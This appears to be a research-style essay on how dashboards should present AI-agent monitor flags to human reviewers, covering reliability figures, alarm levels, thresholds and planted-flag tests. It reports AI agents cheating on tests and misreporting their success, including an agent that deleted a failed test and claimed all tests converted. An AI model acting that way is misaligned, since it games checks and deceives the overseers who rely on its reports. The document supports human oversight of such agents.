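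OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The table shows how a hypothetical monitor would classify 10,000 runs of each model if it caught 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Grok 4.7 |
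|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 80 | 5,090 |
| Cheating runs flagged (90%) | 72 | 4,581 |
| Honest runs | 9,920 | 4,910 |
| Honest runs flagged (5%) | 496 | 246 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 95% |
| Share of unflagged runs with cheating | 0.1% | 10% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged runs that involved cheating. It is 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra (72 of 568) and 95% for Grok 4.7 (4,581 of 4,827). A reviewer who dismissed every "unverified" flag would be right 87% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5% of the time with Grok 4.7. The absence of a flag also means different things for the two models, since one in ten of Grok's unflagged runs would still involve cheating.

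These rates may not hold in ordinary use, where agents may have fewer or different opportunities to cheat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. If 2% of runs involved cheating, 27% of the imaginary monitor's flags would be right. The monitor's error rates could also vary by type of task, so an organisation needs to count how often its own monitor's flags are right.

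### A dashboard entry, field by field

In one of Zhang's cases, an agent updating a software project's tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted. If a monitor flagged a similar run, the dashboard could show an entry like this one, whose details are invented.

| Field | Example | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor observed | The agent deleted one test. Its final message reported all tests converted. [Link to the deleted lines and the message] | Experiments |
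| What has and hasn't been checked | A script confirmed the deletion. Nobody has checked whether the project still needs the test. | Practice elsewhere |
| How often such flags prove right | 26 of the last 200 for this model | Experiments, indirectly |
| Evidence against | The same update removed a feature that the test may have covered. | Argument |
| What you may do on this flag alone | Pause the update and ask its owner about the test. Do not record the run as cheating. | Practice elsewhere |
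| What would settle it | Restore the test and see whether it checks a feature that still exists. | Argument |

The dashboard should show what the monitor observed. A reviewer can confirm "deleted one test" in seconds, whereas "cheating" is an interpretation of it. The dashboard should also link to the raw record, because people in the agent-trace studies accepted wrong answers when the description of the agent's steps seemed sensible. Fact-checking experiments support this approach, since quotations from sources helped people more reliably than an AI's conclusions did.

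A dashboard could explain what has and hasn't been checked about each flag, as organisations that publish cheating statistics already do for their figures. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported, and warned that its tool might have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adjusted its monitor to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases that people had identified to estimate how many it missed. No experiment seems to have compared this kind of explanation with the bare word "unverified".

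A dashboard could show how often such flags prove right, since people respond to how reliable an alarm is. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, using alarms that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. The researchers varied the reliability by changing how common faults were, much as the flags in the example differ in reliability because one model cheats more. When people could not check the alarms and half or fewer were right, most people ignored a significant number of them.

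But a percentage alone can lead people to a poor strategy. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier work by Bliss and colleagues in which most people followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, so they followed roughly 75% of alarms that were right 75% of the time. If people can't tell which alarms are right, they respond correctly only 62.5% of the time with this strategy (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), compared with 75% if they follow every alarm. A reviewer who opened a random 13% of GPT-6.2 Astra's flags would miss 87% of the cheating runs among them. The dashboard should therefore also indicate which flags to open.

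The percentage of past flags that were right is useful only if it is based on enough cases. With 26 right flags out of 200, the true rate is probably between 9% and 18%. With one out of ten, it could be from under 1% to about 45%, so very narrow categories of flag will have too few cases for a useful track record. A low percentage can also lead reviewers to dismiss flags without looking and record them as wrong, which lowers the percentage further. To guard against this, someone who hasn't seen the percentage should investigate a random sample of flags, including dismissed ones.

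**Evidence against.** A monitor that looks for signs of cheating will mostly collect reasons for suspicion. Asking it for innocent explanations as well would make the entry less one-sided, but a weak explanation could persuade a reviewer to dismiss a correct flag. In the most similar experiment, also on fact-checking, showing people an AI's arguments for both answers neither significantly helped nor harmed them.

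The dashboard could state what a reviewer may do based on a flag alone. Detroit's settlement over face recognition specifies what police need before an arrest, instead of just calling a match a lead. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that researchers discussing AI in recruitment at a 2025 seminar also asked for clarity about an overseer's authority. Pausing an update does little harm if the flag is wrong, so under the cost-based rule for security alerts, a pause needs less evidence than an accusation of cheating.

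Researchers at the same seminar wanted the remote overseer of a driverless car to know why the car was asking for help, and what she could do, before she took over. A dashboard for AI agents could similarly suggest a check whose result would depend on whether the agent had cheated. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flagged the run, the estimated chance of cheating would rise from 13% to 72%, but only if the two monitors' errors were independent. Two language models reading the same trace may make the same mistake. Restoring the deleted test and running it would avoid this problem because the result doesn't depend on either model's account.

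No study has tested these six fields together, and they take time to read. If they added one minute per flag, GPT-6.2 Astra's 568 flags would take another nine and a half hours to review.

### Whether to show evidence or a verdict

The "Possible cheating" line gives the monitor's conclusion, while the longer entry mostly gives evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared these approaches in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reports experiments at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

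On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and people without help 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues focused on these 280 sentences, the kind an organisation would send to a reviewer. They divided participants into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. Results for three of the groups show the main pattern.

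| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall they were not significantly more accurate than people without help.

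Everyone who had AI help was told in the introduction that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, and each verdict carried the words "could be incorrect". People still followed wrong verdicts. The experiment had no group that saw the verdicts without warnings, so it can't show whether the warnings reduced the harm. In a follow-up, a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce overreliance.

The case for showing a verdict is stronger when the AI is usually right. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same for any AI, adding both would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. By that estimate, reviewers should see the verdict for flags that are 95% likely to be right, but not for flags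 that are 13% likely to be right. The estimate is rough because the effects were measured on sentences that were difficult for the AI, and checking a sentence differs from checking an agent's run.

People also took considerably longer with the quotations than without help. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, they judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly on their own, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A dashboard that helps new reviewers may therefore not help experienced ones, or may make them less accurate.

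### Whether the reviewer should judge first

A dashboard could hide its verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people to decide before they saw AI advice reduced overreliance. The intensive care physicians chose their own doses before they saw the AI's, and ordinary reviewers for the AI conference wrote their reviews first, but neither study compared this with showing the AI's output first.

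An obvious objection is that first judgments take time. If each took ten minutes, reviewers would spend about 95 hours on 568 flags to find 72 cheating runs. A reviewer who doesn't know what triggered the flag may also read the whole trace and still overlook the deleted test. People also tend to stay too close to their own first estimates, so a reviewer who has just recorded a run as honest may be slow to accept that the monitor was right.

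As a compromise, the dashboard could show the deleted lines straight away, ask the reviewer whether deleting them was justified, and reveal the monitor's reasoning only after she answers. She would still know that something had raised suspicion. Adding some unflagged runs to the queue, each opened at a random step, would make a run's presence there weaker evidence that the monitor had flagged it. It would also help the organisation find cheating that the monitor had missed. This arrangement is untested, and the extra work may be worthwhile only where a wrong decision would be serious.

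### One alarm level or several

A monitor could also use several levels of alarm, such as red for a strong signal and yellow for a weak one. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. While the students worked on orders, an automatic system checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. When the system raised an alarm, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. They had practised with the system and knew how often each kind of alarm was right.

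All three versions of the system were equally good at detecting faults and raised 68 alarms, but they divided them differently.

| Version | Alarm | Share that were right | Alarms followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

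Students followed a similar number of alarms in each version, but chose better ones when there were more levels. The clear benefit was fewer needless repairs. The published shares imply about 22 with one level, 10 with two and 9 with three. They also imply that students ignored about 13, 12 and 9 correct alarms respectively, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults.

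Extra levels may also add less than they seem to. Students ignored nearly all the yellow alarms in the three-level version, as if yellow meant normal, although about six of the 34 yellow alarms were right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated the three levels as two, "act" and "ignore". If so, one well-placed threshold might work as well as three levels.

Agent dashboards have an advantage over the simulated plant because reviewers can look at the record before they decide. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people ignored unreliable alarms far less often when they had access to the underlying data. This held regardless of how much effort checking took, but adding another task changed the result. A yellow flag with a link to the deleted lines may therefore get more attention than a yellow light alone, at least from a reviewer who isn't too busy.

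The dashboard's colours should reflect how often flags prove right, not just the monitor's raw score. If every score above 0.8 turned red, a red flag could be right 13% of the time for one model and 95% for another, and reviewers would learn to distrust the colour.

### Whether to hold back weak signals

Designers could also raise the threshold so that reviewers never see the weakest flags. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) uses this approach in a system that listens for hazards a driver can't see. It starts with the number of false alarms people can tolerate, then sets the threshold to catch as many real hazards as possible within that limit. The choice of limit matters because a small percentage can still mean many alarms. Allowing false alarms in 1% of short time windows produced 58 an hour, and allowing them in 5% produced 262. (These are rough figures from about six minutes of hazard-free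 recordings.)

Suppose an organisation runs GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 times a day and its reviewers can examine 100 flags. If they choose 100 of the 568 flags at random, they will find about 13 of the 80 cheating runs. Now suppose a stricter threshold catches only 60% of cheating runs but wrongly flags just 0.5% of honest ones. It produces about 98 flags, so the reviewers can examine them all and find 48 cheating runs, almost four times as many as before, even though the monitor flags fewer of the cheating runs.

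Sorting all 568 flags by strength could achieve the same result, and reviewers could continue down the list on a quiet day. But reviewers who see a long list of unopened warnings may get used to ignoring flags. The list may also look bad after an incident if an investigator finds that the dashboard had shown the relevant flag for a week.

Weak flags can still reveal a pattern across many runs that no single run would show. At the assumed error rates, the monitor should flag about 57 of every 1,000 GPT-6.2 Astra runs. If it flags 120 per 1,000 after an update, and its error rates haven't changed, the agent's cheating rate has risen from 0.8% to about 8%. The monitor may instead be making more errors on the new version's work, but either explanation deserves investigation. The seminar group on recruitment wanted dashboards that combined individual cases with overall figures. An organisation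 could do this by keeping weak flags out of the review queue but including them in weekly totals.

### What overseers and researchers ask for

People who check AI output often want help deciding where to look. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading each answer themselves and later judged this inefficient.

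Participants then designed their own screens. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and three wanted information on the AI's confidence. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least sure about, "where they need me most". Participants also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only a button for finishing the whole task, because deciding on every answer drew them back into grading.

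Removing those buttons from an agent dashboard would be risky because the organisation would lose its record of which flags a reviewer had examined and what she had decided, and so couldn't calculate how often the flags proved right. It could require a decision on each flag but not on every run.

The participants graded exams rather than overseeing agents, and Faas and colleagues didn't test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors. Some requests could make oversight worse. For example, two groups wanted a friendly, human-like AI to talk to, which the researchers warn could increase bias.

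The seminar participants asked for reliable alerts and interfaces that track an AI's history. They wanted studies comparing different designs, and measures of how well overseers detect errors, how much effort this takes and how the AI performs without oversight. They also planned to develop software that would make oversight testable.

### A test with planted flags

An organisation could test its own label by mixing flags with known answers into the reviewers' normal queue. *Cry Wolf* (2020) is a precedent from security, an online platform where people decide whether to escalate simulated alerts and which scores true and false alarms separately. It was built to study how the rate of false alarms affects analysts, but the same method would work for labels.

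Runs with known answers are available for AI agents too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, and software can detect when an agent takes one without relying on a person's or a language model's opinion. The organisation could run its monitor on the published traces, then take correct flags from flagged runs in which the agent used a built-in cheat and wrong flags from those that experts found honest. Attaching false flags to ordinary honest runs would make the test too easy, because a monitor's real mistakes usually involve something that looks suspicious.

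Reviewers would see three versions of the dashboard: flags without a label, flags marked "unverified", and the six-field entry. Each reviewer would use one version for a week at a time, in random order. Mixing the versions within a day could mislead people, since a flag without a label may look verified when it appears beside one marked "unverified".

The organisation would then score right and wrong flags separately. These results are invented:

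| Version | Right flags confirmed | Wrong flags dismissed | Correct decisions if 13% of flags are right | Correct decisions if 95% of flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| "Unverified" | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Six fields | 80% | 75% | 76% | 80% |

In this example, the "unverified" label makes reviewers dismiss more flags, both right and wrong, which gains 7 points with GPT-6.2 Astra and loses 9 with Grok 4.7. The six fields help with both models because reviewers dismiss more wrong flags without dismissing more right ones.

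The test would need roughly 290 decisions on right flags and 350 on wrong flags for each version to have a good chance of detecting 10-point differences. Twenty reviewers who each saw five planted flags a day could make all of these decisions in about four weeks. Planting so many right flags would change the mix of right and wrong flags in the queue, so the track record in the six-field entry would be false unless it covered the combined queue of real and planted flags.

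Reviewers should know in advance that some flags are planted, even though this may make them more careful with all three versions. The organisation would also have to remove the planted flags before anyone paused a real project because of them. Experts could re-examine a random sample of live flags from each version, including those that reviewers dismissed, to check whether the results apply to real work.
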